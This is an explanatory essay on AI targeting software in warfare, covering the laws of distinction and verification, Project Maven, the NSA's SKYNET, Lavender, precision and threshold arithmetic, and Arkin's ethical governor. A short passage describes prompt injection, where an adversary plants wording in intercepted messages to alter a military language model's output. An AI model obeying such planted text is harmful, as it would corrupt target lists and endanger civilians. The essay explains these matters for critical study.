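# AI in Warfare, the Conscience of Soldiers and the Principle of Discrimination

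## What do discrimination and conscience ask of the person who fires?

Armed forces now use software to help choose what they attack. The software shows an operator a name or a marked building, and the operator approves or rejects it. Suppose it shows a two-storey house, with a note that a member of an armed group lives there. The operator has never seen the house. If the operator approves the target, the strike will probably kill whoever is inside. Rejecting it may leave a fighter free to kill someone else.

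Discrimination and conscience both place demands on the person who decides to fire, and both are much older than computers. Discrimination is the moral principle that fighters may aim attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians as such. Conscience is a person's own judgement that a particular act is right or wrong, together with the readiness to act on that judgement and answer for it. Software can take over much of the work of finding and sorting targets that used to come before a decision to fire, and some weapons select and strike a target with no further human decision.

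### The rule of distinction

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, expresses discrimination as a rule called distinction. The fullest text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 prohibits targeting civilians. It also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which include firing at no specific military objective or using a weapon that cannot be aimed at one. Civilians keep this protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Soldiers are also protected once they surrender, fall into enemy hands or are too badly wounded to fight.

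Whether the house on the screen is a lawful target depends largely on Article 52, which defines a military objective as an object that both makes an effective contribution to military action by its "nature, location, purpose or use" and whose destruction would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A house is not military by nature, so the operator has to know how people are using it. If the real target is the man who sleeps there, the operator instead needs to know whether he belongs to the enemy's forces or is a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting now.

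Whether an object is a lawful target can change over time. A tank is a military objective by nature and remains one. A bus that carries soldiers is a military objective by use, and it regains its protection when it goes back to carrying only civilians. This example comes from the *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law. A correct database entry about a target can therefore become false even if no one edits it.

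Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Under Article 52(3), if attackers doubt whether a place normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, a place of worship or a house, is serving military action, they must presume that it is not.

Not every state has accepted these clauses. The United States and Iran signed the Protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, which counts 175 ratifications as of June 2025. The ban on attacking civilians still binds these states as customary law, which grows out of settled state practice. It is less certain that the rule of doubt does. In the first version of its Law of War Manual, published in 2015, the US Defense Department denied that customary law contains any presumption of civilian status. It argued that such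 a presumption might demand too much certainty for real combat and could tempt defenders to stop keeping their forces apart from civilians. But the 2015 text, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, also barred attacks on civilians based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations".

In July 2023 the Department of Defense revised its Law of War Manual to include a duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, called this a significant change in the department's reading of the law that left confusion about how to apply it. In a companion article, the Lieber Institute's *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, a lawyer who had worked under the old guidance wrote that doubt "almost always exists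 in targeting operations" and that military lawyers now had to advise commanders without being able to say how much certainty overcomes the presumption.

The complaint is fair, but it applies equally to the treaty, since neither Article 50 nor Article 52 contains a threshold. A presumption settles which way to decide when there isn't enough evidence, but not how much is enough. People can make judgements for a long time without settling that question, but if a program attaches a score to each name, somebody has to pick the score above which a name goes on the list.

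### The duty to verify

Article 57 places a duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must take every practicable step to make sure that a target is military and has no special protection. An operator with real power to reject a target decides upon an attack in any ordinary sense of the words. If it becomes apparent that a target is not military, the attack must stop. If several objectives would bring a similar advantage, attackers must choose the one that puts civilians in least danger.

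When Algeria joined the Protocol, it declared that "feasible" means feasible "in view of the circumstances and the information and means available at the time" (the text is in the legal database of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency). On that reading, a force with better sensors must check more than a force without them, but an operator with one minute can check less than an operator with an hour. Article 57 sets no minimum for the time a commander must allow.

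The international lawyer Aurel Sari divides verification into four tasks in *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026). The attacker gathers information about the target, assesses how reliable it is, determines the target's legal status, and then confirms that the person or object about to be hit is that target. Sari calls this last task individuation. For the operator, it means asking whether the man in the house tonight is the man on the list. The task is easy to overlook, but even if everyone agrees that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, the attacker must still establish whether the object a sensor has found is a launcher or an ice-cream van. Sari finds support in national practice, including Norway's military manual, which requires a planned attack to locate "the right person".

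None of this requires the person who fires to be certain. Sari reports that the appeals judges in the case of Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb leader convicted of war crimes, based the test on what the attacker could reasonably have believed about the specific object, given the information available. An honest and careful operator can therefore approve a strike on the wrong house without breaking the law.

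### Intended deaths, foreseen deaths and mistakes

Distinction does not make every civilian death unlawful. Suppose the man is a lawful target and a family lives next door. Under the rule of proportionality, attackers must hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, so the law leaves the weighing to whoever decides, based on what that person expects beforehand.

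An older piece of moral reasoning supports the rule. The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas' discussion of killing in self-defence, concerns acts that have a good effect and a bad one. Such an act is permissible on four conditions:

- the act itself is good or at least neutral;
- the agent intends only the good effect;
- the bad effect is not the means by which the good one comes about;
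- the good is weighty enough to justify the bad, and the agent takes care to keep the harm down.

Philosophers usually explain the difference between intending and foreseeing deaths with two bombers. The tactical bomber attacks an arms factory knowing that people nearby will die. The terror bomber kills the same number of people to frighten the rest into surrender. If by luck everyone survived, the tactical bomber would still have achieved his aim, but the terror bomber would have failed.

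The philosopher Robert Holmes, in *On War and Morality* (1989), objected that attackers can describe almost any harm as unintended, which makes the doctrine "limitlessly elastic". Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the best-known modern account of the ethics of war, contains a stricter version. *Warriors and War Algorithms* (Thorne, 2020) summarises Walzer as allowing that unforeseen evil may be acceptable in war but requiring soldiers to minimise all the evil they can foresee. Walzer thought soldiers should accept some risk to themselves to do so. This partly answers Holmes's objection, because attackers who did not intend a harm still fail the test if they could have reduced it and did not bother.

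Neither bomber's case covers killing by mistake. Thorne, a US Air Force officer, retells a story from Lucas Kunce, a Marine who served in Iraq and Afghanistan. Kunce's team killed a civilian holding a shoe because they believed he was throwing a grenade. The Marines aimed at him, so his death was not a side effect of an attack on something else, and double effect cannot excuse them. Any excuse has to depend on whether their belief was reasonable and whether they had any chance to check it. Kunce told the story as an argument for military AI, on the grounds that better tools might have let his team see the shoe.

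A list of targets makes the same problem harder because it can contain false positives, which are people or objects wrongly marked as legitimate targets. An operator who knows that some share of the names is wrong can foresee the overall toll, even though each wrongful death is a mistake and the operator cannot tell which approvals will kill civilians. Walzer's requirement would seem to apply here too, so soldiers would have to work to reduce the error rate, because it is a foreseeable evil.

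### Why the soldier's own judgement counts

Aquinas held that conscience is the act of applying what one knows to something one has done or is about to do. The application can be wrong even when the knowledge is sound, as when a soldier is certain that nobody may kill the innocent but misjudges the man in front of him. People therefore have to exercise conscience in each particular case. An operator who knows the rules by heart but approves names without examining them is not using his moral knowledge. Privately judging that a strike is wrong helps no one if the operator still approves it, so conscience also includes the readiness to act on that judgement and to answer for the decision.

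Armies run on orders, but an individual soldier's judgement still matters. In the just war tradition, which runs from Augustine and Aquinas to philosophers working today, rulers are responsible for going to war, while soldiers and rulers are both responsible for how it is fought. Walzer argues that political and military leaders bear responsibility for the war itself, partly because an ordinary soldier is badly placed to judge whether it is just and has little say in whether it happens. Soldiers on both sides are therefore moral equals as long as they fight within the rules. But they are responsible for their conduct in battle, because they see who is in front of them and decide whether to shoot. The law likewise requires soldiers to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, meaning those whose illegality would be obvious to any reasonable soldier.

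Jeff McMahan has argued since the mid-2000s that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause are not the moral equals of those who defend themselves against it, and that soldiers should therefore assess the war itself and refuse to fight if it is unjust. He does not favour prosecuting soldiers for taking part in an unjust war. His view gives the individual more to judge than Walzer's does, so it does not support an operator who would rather leave the judging to the system.

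If soldiers answer for their conduct because of what they can see and do, one could conclude that an operator who sees only a name and a score on a screen bears less responsibility than a Marine in the street. One could also conclude that nobody should approve a killing on so little information. The second conclusion fits Article 57 better, since the article requires the people who decide to do what they feasibly can to find out more.

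### From target lists to autonomous weapons

How much is left for the operator to judge depends on the system. A targeting support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets, which a person then approves or rejects. Some weapons steer themselves, or lock on to a target that a person has already picked. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, which excludes both targeting support systems and these weapons. US policy uses a similar definition and, as Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by AWS*, defines the operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system.

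States have nearly agreed on the description. A UN group of government experts included a similar one in a report. The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told delegates, according to a United Nations transcript. In November, states agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on such weapons, though without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as reported in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

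An autonomous weapon need not contain any AI. The ICRC counts landmines as autonomous weapons, along with the close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that Sari describes, is more selective. A crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, searching for radar emissions, and compares what it detects with a stored library of enemy air-defence signals. It dives on a match but breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. Sari's other example, the SPICE-250, learns before the strike what types of target look like, then matches its camera's view against them.

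A common shorthand describes these arrangements by the human's role. With a human "in the loop", a person must start each attack. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can attack by itself while a person supervises and can override it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody intervenes after activation. These phrases leave out how much time the person has, what the person can see, and whether anyone ever rejects a target. According to the ICRC, a human supervises almost all autonomous weapons in real time, and armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians. The ICRC also reports a recent trend towards loosening those limits.

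An operator using a targeting support system can in principle complete all four of Sari's verification tasks before the strike, but nobody can do so with a weapon that finds its own target. The ICRC holds that only humans may determine whether an attack is lawful, so users must satisfy themselves before activating such a weapon that every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. Sari replies that nobody can have verified a specific target at activation, because there isn't one yet. He reads the law as allowing a machine to carry out parts of the duty to verify so long as a human remains answerable, and argues that a strict version of the ICRC's view would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim. He accepts that current systems cannot make the value-laden judgements of proportionality. An autonomous weapon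 would therefore have to hand control back to a person, which would slow it down, or break off the attack whenever civilians or their property might suffer, which would make it less useful.

Sari is right about the timing, but the ICRC's approach works reasonably well when the target is military by nature and civilians are far away, because then it hardly matters which enemy radar the Harpy finds. It is much harder to apply to buses, and harder still to people, who can surrender between activation and strike. The ICRC makes a similar distinction, and wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature.

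The Harpy and the man with the shoe also show that whether attacks hit the right people and things is a separate question from whether someone answers for the decision. When a Harpy dives on an enemy radar, it hits a lawful target that no person has judged. Kunce's team could see the man and made the judgement themselves, but they killed a civilian. Better sensors might have saved him, but sensors alone would not mean that a person had judged the Harpy's target.

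## How does software decide whom or what to mark as a target?

A good camera can show whether a man is holding a shoe or a grenade, but not whether the man who sleeps in the two-storey house belongs to an armed group. Targeting software attempts to determine both, mostly through machine learning. Engineers give a program many examples with known answers, and the program adjusts itself until its answers match them. The resulting model turns a new image or record into a score.

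Recognising a tank, inferring that someone belongs to an armed group, and combining many sources into a proposed strike differ greatly in difficulty, but people call all of them "AI". *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that the label muddles the debate, because a criticism of one system often doesn't apply to another.

### Recognising an object

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to drone video, because it had far more footage than its analysts could review. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a satellite company's technology chief, who estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. To train a model for this work, people mark the vehicles in recorded footage by hand, and the model learns to find similar shapes in new footage.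 The current software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, draws a yellow box around each possible target, and a person confirms or corrects the label.

This is the easiest of the three tasks because an analyst can see the mistake if the model puts a box around a tractor and labels it a tank. But good training examples are scarce. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on responsibility for civilian harm, notes that databases of military objects hold far less data than databases of everyday things such as dogs. A South Korean anti-tank missile uses a model trained on more than 800,000 frames, which Wood and colleagues calculate is only about four to nine hours of video.

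A model can also fail when the surroundings change. According to 2024 Bloomberg figures relayed by Nordot, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, but Maven's figure fell to 30% in snow. Although the software has changed a good deal since then, the drop illustrates a general weakness. A model learns whatever features distinguish its training examples, which may include the sand behind a tank.

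Even a correct detection can lead to the wrong people being killed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike in the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he was telling the truth, the model still worked as designed, because there was a vehicle there and the model had not been trained to determine who was inside.

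### Inferring who belongs to an armed group

Armies rarely publish how they infer membership. The most detailed public account is a set of 2012 slides from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which the news site The Intercept released as *SKYNET* (2015). The slides describe the NSA's search for couriers working for al-Qaeda's leaders, covering every step from raw data to a ranked list.

The NSA collected records of where about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan had been and how their owners used them. Analysts calculated 80 features from these records. One was how many different phone masts a phone had connected to, chosen because couriers travelled more than most people.

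**Labelling.** The analysts had only seven phones that they believed belonged to couriers. For comparison, they picked 100,000 other phones at random and assumed that none of those belonged to couriers.

They trained a model on six of the seven and the random phones, then tested whether it could find the one left out. They repeated this for each of the seven. Looking for phones close to the couriers' average behaviour worked badly. A random forest, which builds many chains of yes-or-no questions about the features and combines their results by majority vote, did much better.

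**Scoring.** The model gave every phone a score for how closely it resembled the couriers' phones. A score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance that a phone belongs to a courier only if someone has checked that about 80 in every 100 phones with that score do. Seven known cases are too few to check this.

A phone counts as suspicious if its score is above a set threshold. The slides report very low false alarm rates "if we're allowed to miss half of them". At that threshold, the model wrongly flagged 0.18% of the other phones. There were only seven phones to find, and half of seven is three or four, so the miss rate rested on very little evidence.

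The NSA ran its models on all 55 million phones and sorted them by score. When it trained the models on more examples, the top 500 included 21 phones that the agency was already monitoring, which the team took as a sign that its approach was promising. The slides provide very little evidence about the other 479.

Analysts then checked who owned the highest-scoring phones. Of those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the top one probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, who worked for the broadcaster Al Jazeera. The slide lists organisational memberships beside his job, so whoever made it may not have considered his high score a mistake. But a reporter who meets militants would travel and make calls much as a courier does, whether or not he worked for them.

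The data scientist Patrick Ball called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how it trained the model, according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*. The slides do not support that headline, since they record no strike made because of a score, and SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* disputed the headline too. Ball told the magazine that random forests are a good method; his complaint was about how the NSA had used one.

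According to press interviews that Wood and colleagues summarise, Israel's Lavender similarly uses phone patterns, social media connections and changes of address to give each person a risk score, and flags the people with the highest scores.

### Combining sources into a proposed strike

After software has marked a vehicle or given a name a score, somebody still has to link the target to a place and a time, check what else is nearby and choose a weapon. In 2024, US Central Command's version of the Maven Smart System put data from 179 sources on one map, according to CSIS. When the user selects a target, the software uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or launchers that could hit it. The user can then order the strike from the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using the system matched a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000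 staff.

During the US attack on Iran in early 2026, Maven also proposed targets. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Washington Post report that the system suggested hundreds, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also cites a Guardian report that the software recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike.

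Combining sources can correct errors. If a camera model marks a tank and a radar finds no metal there, the analyst has a reason to look again. But combining sources can also pass errors along. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of military AI, described the process in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* as a chain of algorithms in which each passes its flaws to the next. If a proposal depends on three separate steps and each is right nine times in ten, all three will be right only about 73% of the time. Agreement between sources is also weak evidence if they all repeat the same mistaken report.

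Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are a recent addition to targeting software. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, says the system used in Iran combined computer vision with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. According to CSIS, the two main additions are that analysts can question the system in ordinary language and that the model can search thousands of detections for patterns over time. A former technology chief for Maven told Manson that language models also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and draft possible responses. An unnamed official told her that they make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but neither figure measures accuracy.

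Language models also make mistakes that are harder to spot. Khlaaf cited an Associated Press investigation into Israel's use of such a model to translate intercepted Arabic. The model confused a word for "payment" with one for "payload", which put people on a target list, though someone caught the error. Anyone can check a box around a tractor by looking at the picture, but checking a translation requires the original and someone who can read it. In 2023, the workshop report *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* warned that models summarising surveillance data could add plausible but false details that were hard to detect under pressure.

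### Counting the errors

Reports often describe a system as so many per cent "accurate", which says little about a target list. In late 2017 an early Maven model in the Middle East identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy after a week, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. In Somalia, where the military also introduced Maven that year, its detections were wrong more than half the time, according to Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book. The two reports come from different places and may well measure different things, so they need not conflict. Three measures are more useful:

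- Sensitivity is the share of real fighters whom the system marks.
- The false positive rate is the share of people who are not fighters whom it marks anyway.
- Precision is the share of marked people who really are fighters.

Engineers can measure the first two on test data. An operator looking at a name needs the third, which also depends on how many fighters there are. If *F* is the number of fighters, *C* the number of other people, *s* the sensitivity and *r* the false positive rate, then:

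precision = *sF* / (*sF* + *rC*)

In a hypothetical territory of 1,000,000 adults, 30,000 are fighters. A system with a sensitivity of 90% marks 27,000 of the fighters and misses 3,000. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also marks 9,700 of the other 970,000 adults. The list has 36,700 names, and about 74% of them are fighters.

| Fighters among 1,000,000 adults | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Fighters marked | Others marked | Precision |
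|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 90% | 1% | 27,000 | 9,700 | about 74% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 1% | 2,700 | 9,970 | about 21% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 3% | 28,500 | 29,100 | about 49% |

The software is the same in the second row, but there are fewer fighters to find, so people wrongly marked at the same small error rate make up most of the list. This could happen during a war if most of the fighters die or flee and the army keeps running the same model at the same threshold. Its new lists would get worse even though every test of the model gives the same result as before.

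The effect is extreme when the people sought are very rare. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* applied SKYNET's false alarm rate of 0.18% to all 55 million phones and got about 99,000 false positives. Even the lowest rate in the slides, 0.008%, would give about 4,400. Overall accuracy does not show this problem, since a program that never marked anyone in the invented territory with 3,000 fighters would classify 99.7% of adults correctly.

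### What the figures leave out

These calculations assume that someone knows who the fighters are. In practice, engineers measure sensitivity and false alarms against labels that may be wrong. SKYNET's analysts got more examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier", then keeping the phone numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. The false alarm rate fell from 0.18% to 0.008%, but the analysts had partly chosen the new examples for the behaviour that the model was supposed to discover. A lower error rate on such data may only mean that the model has learned what the analysts already suspected.

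A system could be 100% precise at finding people connected to an armed group and still put civilians on its list. SKYNET was used to find couriers, and Lavender's score, as Wood and colleagues describe it, ranks people by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat. Neither criterion is the same as belonging to the enemy's forces or taking a direct part in hostilities. Someone can carry messages for an armed group, or be related to its members, without being a lawful target.

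Records also go out of date. A phone passes to a brother, or a family moves into a house that a fighter has left, and the old entry still produces a high score. The meaning of the evidence can change too. Frequent changes of address might help to identify a fighter in peacetime, but once bombing has driven people from their homes, a large part of the civilian population also moves often. The ICRC's *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems* (2024) distinguishes between bias that exists before a system is built, bias that arises from its technical design, and bias that emerges in use. Mistaking displaced families for fighters would be an example of the last kind, and a test on peacetime data would not reveal it.

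Enemy fighters have good reason to make the data misleading, and they can do so by building decoys, leaving their phones at home or giving them to someone else. An army that relies on language models also has to worry about prompt injection. In this attack, which the 2023 workshop report describes, an adversary plants wording that alters a model's output. Someone who expects the army to intercept his messages could try this without access to its computers.

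A model with a 1% false positive rate makes the same kind of mistake each time, so its errors are not spread evenly over the population. If it mistakes reporters for couriers, it will do so for many reporters, and a second model trained on the same data may confirm the error. Human analysts share prejudices too, but they also make different mistakes from one another, which gives colleagues some chance of noticing them.

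### Choosing the threshold

The third row of the invented example shows the effect of lowering the score needed for a place on the list. The system finds 1,500 more fighters but also marks 19,400 more people who are not fighters, or about 13 for each extra fighter. The whole list has a precision of about 49%, which obscures the fact that only about 7% of the added names belong to fighters.

Technical analysis can't settle whether that is worth doing. If the people who set the threshold think that wrongly marking a civilian is *H* times as bad as missing a fighter, they should mark someone only if the probability that the person is a fighter is greater than *H* / (1 + *H*). That threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 90% if marking a civilian is nine times as bad. Accepting names with a 7% chance means treating one missed fighter as at least as bad as 13 wrongly marked civilians.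 Many people would refuse to put a number on this, with good reason, since the principle of discrimination does not permit attacks on civilians in exchange for some number of dead fighters. But any threshold implies a number, even if nobody has worked it out. A strict threshold can also lead to deaths, because the fighters it misses may go on to kill people.

A loose threshold may be quite reasonable for a list of phones to investigate rather than targets to strike, and SKYNET's analysts were compiling roughly that kind of list. If careful reviewers examine every name, they may remove most of the civilians. This is a good defence of a loose threshold as long as the list is still used only for investigation and the reviewers have time. At an hour per name, 100 analysts working ten hours a day would need about 37 days for the stricter list in the example and about 58 for the looser one. The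 person who sets the threshold therefore also decides how much work the reviewers have and, if the deadline doesn't move, how little time they can give each name.

Sometimes nobody openly chooses a threshold. If a commander wants 100 targets a day from a ranked list, the hundredth name's score becomes the threshold, and it falls as the army works down the list. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that armed forces mainly use these systems to generate "as many potential high-value military targets for strikes as possible". An army with that aim will tend to go further down the list.

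The treaty's rule of doubt doesn't specify how much doubt is enough to treat someone as a civilian, so whoever sets the threshold decides this for a million people at once. The operator sees one person at a time and, unless told where the threshold is and how it changes the list, can't distinguish a name from the original 36,700 from one of the 20,900 that the looser setting added.

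## Can such software tell combatants from civilians well enough?

The choice of threshold would matter less if the software rarely mistook civilians for combatants. Both software and soldiers will always make some mistakes, but supporters of military AI argue that the software could make fewer.

### The case for the machine

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He didn't expect them to be perfect, and thought it too early to tell whether his project would succeed.

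His best reason is that a robot does not have to protect itself. A soldier who sees a man raise something dark may die if he waits to find out what it is. A commander can order a robot to wait, because losing it costs only money. A robot in the place of Kunce's Marines could have waited until it was clear that the man was holding a shoe.

Robots also don't get frightened or angry, or want revenge for a dead friend. People under stress tend to fit new information to what they already believe, which may have contributed to the US warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Arkin thought robots could avoid this mistake. A robot could combine information from more sources than a person can in the same time, and one that worked alongside soldiers could report crimes that fellow soldiers would keep quiet about.

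Arkin supported this with a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on soldiers and Marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and 17% agreed that they should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated someone.

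The respondents were describing themselves, so the true figures may be worse. But the survey measured cruelty and contempt, not how often soldiers mistake a civilian for a fighter. Software without anger can still mistake a reporter for a courier. The commander who sets the weapon's limits can also still be angry, and a robot will apply his settings without hesitating.

### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory designed a program that it called an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds. It sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the part that fires, and it runs four checks in order:

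1. **Certainty.** Each possible target arrives with a label, such as "combatant", and a figure for how certain the label is. If the figure is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the governor withholds fire, and the robot may move to get a better view.
2. **Prohibitions.** The program compares the attack with every ban in force, whether it comes from the laws of war or from the orders for that mission. Breaking a single ban blocks the attack. If an identified target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot tells friendly forces to take a prisoner.
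3. **Obligation.** At least one order must require the attack, for example an order to engage enemy convoys. Otherwise the robot holds its fire.
4. **Proportionality.** The program tries different weapons and release points, discards those that would break a ban, and picks the one that should cause the least harm. It then looks up how much civilian harm a table allows for a target of that importance. If every option exceeds the limit, it blocks the attack.

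When the governor blocks an attack, it notifies the operator and the robot's planning software, which can search for an alternative. The default is therefore to hold fire, which is a sensible design for a weapon.

The laboratory demonstrated the program on a simulated drone. In one scenario the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because its rules protected cemeteries. In another it found a convoy between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor chose a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The values in the table that allowed this were invented for the demonstration.

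In both scenarios, the governor started from the statement "Target Is Discriminated". Other software had to supply that statement, and the designers acknowledged they were assuming that somebody would eventually build it. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, centred his criticism on this assumption in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012). He pointed out that the governor has no sensors and no means of telling a grandmother in a wheelchair from a tank. He also borrowed the phrase "wishful mnemonics" from the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who used it for names that describe what programmers hope their code does. McDermott suggested replacing such names with something like "G0034" to see whether anyone was still convinced. "Target Is Discriminated" would fail that test, because the governor runs the same way when the statement is false.

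A governor could still prevent some wrongful attacks. An army that knows where the hospitals are can program its weapons not to strike them, and following that rule doesn't require judging who anyone is. But a governor can't protect a civilian whom other software has already labelled a combatant.

### A duty to use the better weapon

If a weapon tells people apart better than the alternatives, the law may require attackers to use it. Article 57 obliges them to choose weapons and methods that minimise incidental harm to civilians. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), a legal defence of autonomous weapons, gives the example of an enemy headquarters in a city. Most of the people inside are military, but five to ten are civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries. The example assumes that the target is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths.

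A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. The attacker also has a small armed drone that recognises uniforms very reliably but weapons less reliably. The drone would kill the soldiers but also three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The paper concludes that using the bomb would be illegal.

One could object that the bomb kills the cleaners as a side effect, while the drone picks them out and shoots them. The paper replies that only people carry out attacks, and that the commander aims either weapon at the headquarters, knowing roughly how many civilians will die. A bomb can't distinguish civilians from combatants at all. The reply is persuasive about the choice between these two weapons, since the cleaners are no better off if they die as a side effect.

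But the example assumes that everyone already knows the building is a headquarters, which is often the hard part. It also leaves out the option of a drone whose operator watches through the camera and might notice the mop. The philosopher Peter Asaro, who founded a committee for robot arms control with Sharkey and others in 2009, argues that if technology ever becomes better than people at recognising combatants, it can advise human operators instead of replacing them. That requires a radio link, which the enemy may jam, and an operator with enough time to look. Where an army can't have both, the autonomous drone might still be the least harmful weapon available.

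### What counts as taking part

A headquarters stays a headquarters while the drone is on its way. A person's status can depend on what he is doing at that moment, since civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The treaty doesn't define that phrase. Melzer (2009), in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, set out the Red Cross's reading after an expert process that began in 2003. An act counts as direct participation only if it passes all of three tests:

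- **Threshold of harm.** The act is likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or else to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects from attack.
- **Direct causation.** The harm follows in one causal step, either from the act or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part.
- **Belligerent nexus.** The purpose of the act is to cause that harm in support of one side and to the detriment of the other.

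Passing on the enemy's position for an attack meets the tests. Making ammunition, sheltering soldiers or spreading propaganda does not, even though an army may be unable to fight without such help. The ICRC's experts discussed a woman who repeatedly looked into a building where troops had taken cover so she could show the attackers their position. They thought her status depended on how important her information was to the attack. Even a camera that recorded her every movement might not show how important the information was, and the footage would look the same if she were looking for her son.

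A weapon isn't conclusive evidence that someone is a combatant either. A man firing a rifle in a street may be fighting for one side or defending his shop from looters, and defending a shop lacks the connection to the war that the last test requires.

The ICRC's guidance also rules out striking a civilian between attacks because he has joined in several and might reasonably be expected to do so again. The ICRC argues that attackers cannot reliably establish what such a person did before or what he still intends, and so would kill civilians on guesswork. Members of an organised armed group whose continuing role is to fight, however, can lose protection between battles too. Old phone records might therefore help to show that a man belongs to such a group, but using them to predict that a civilian will fight again doesn't make him a lawful target. A system that scores people by how threatening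 they are could give the group member and the civilian the same score.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* accepts that software will have trouble spotting lookouts and people who carry supplies to fighting units. It proposes treating everyone whose status is unclear as a civilian until there is conclusive evidence otherwise, such as someone aiming a weapon at friendly troops. Soldiers facing fighters without uniforms often have to follow the same rule. A machine can wait longer for such evidence because, as Arkin argues, it has no life to lose. But the rule would miss much of what insurgents do, so an army that wanted more targets would be tempted to loosen it.

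### Surrender and wounds

Enemy soldiers also stop being lawful targets when they surrender or can no longer defend themselves. Critics of autonomous weapons often say that machines will fail to recognise surrender because they can't read intentions. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that this isn't necessary, because the treaty protects a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". Laying down a weapon and raising both hands is a visible pattern, and according to the paper, some existing systems can already recognise it.

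Software can recognize raised hands as a sign of surrender only if its sensor can detect them. A tank crew can climb out and raise their hands, but a missile that finds tanks by radar cannot detect the gesture.

Wounds are harder to judge, because an injured soldier who keeps fighting remains a target. The legal test is whether the attacker should have recognised, from the information reasonably available, that the soldier was out of action. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and see that someone has lost his weapon, but a pilot strafing the same trench can't and isn't legally expected to. The paper concludes that the standard for an autonomous weapon depends on its sensors and its distance from the fighting.

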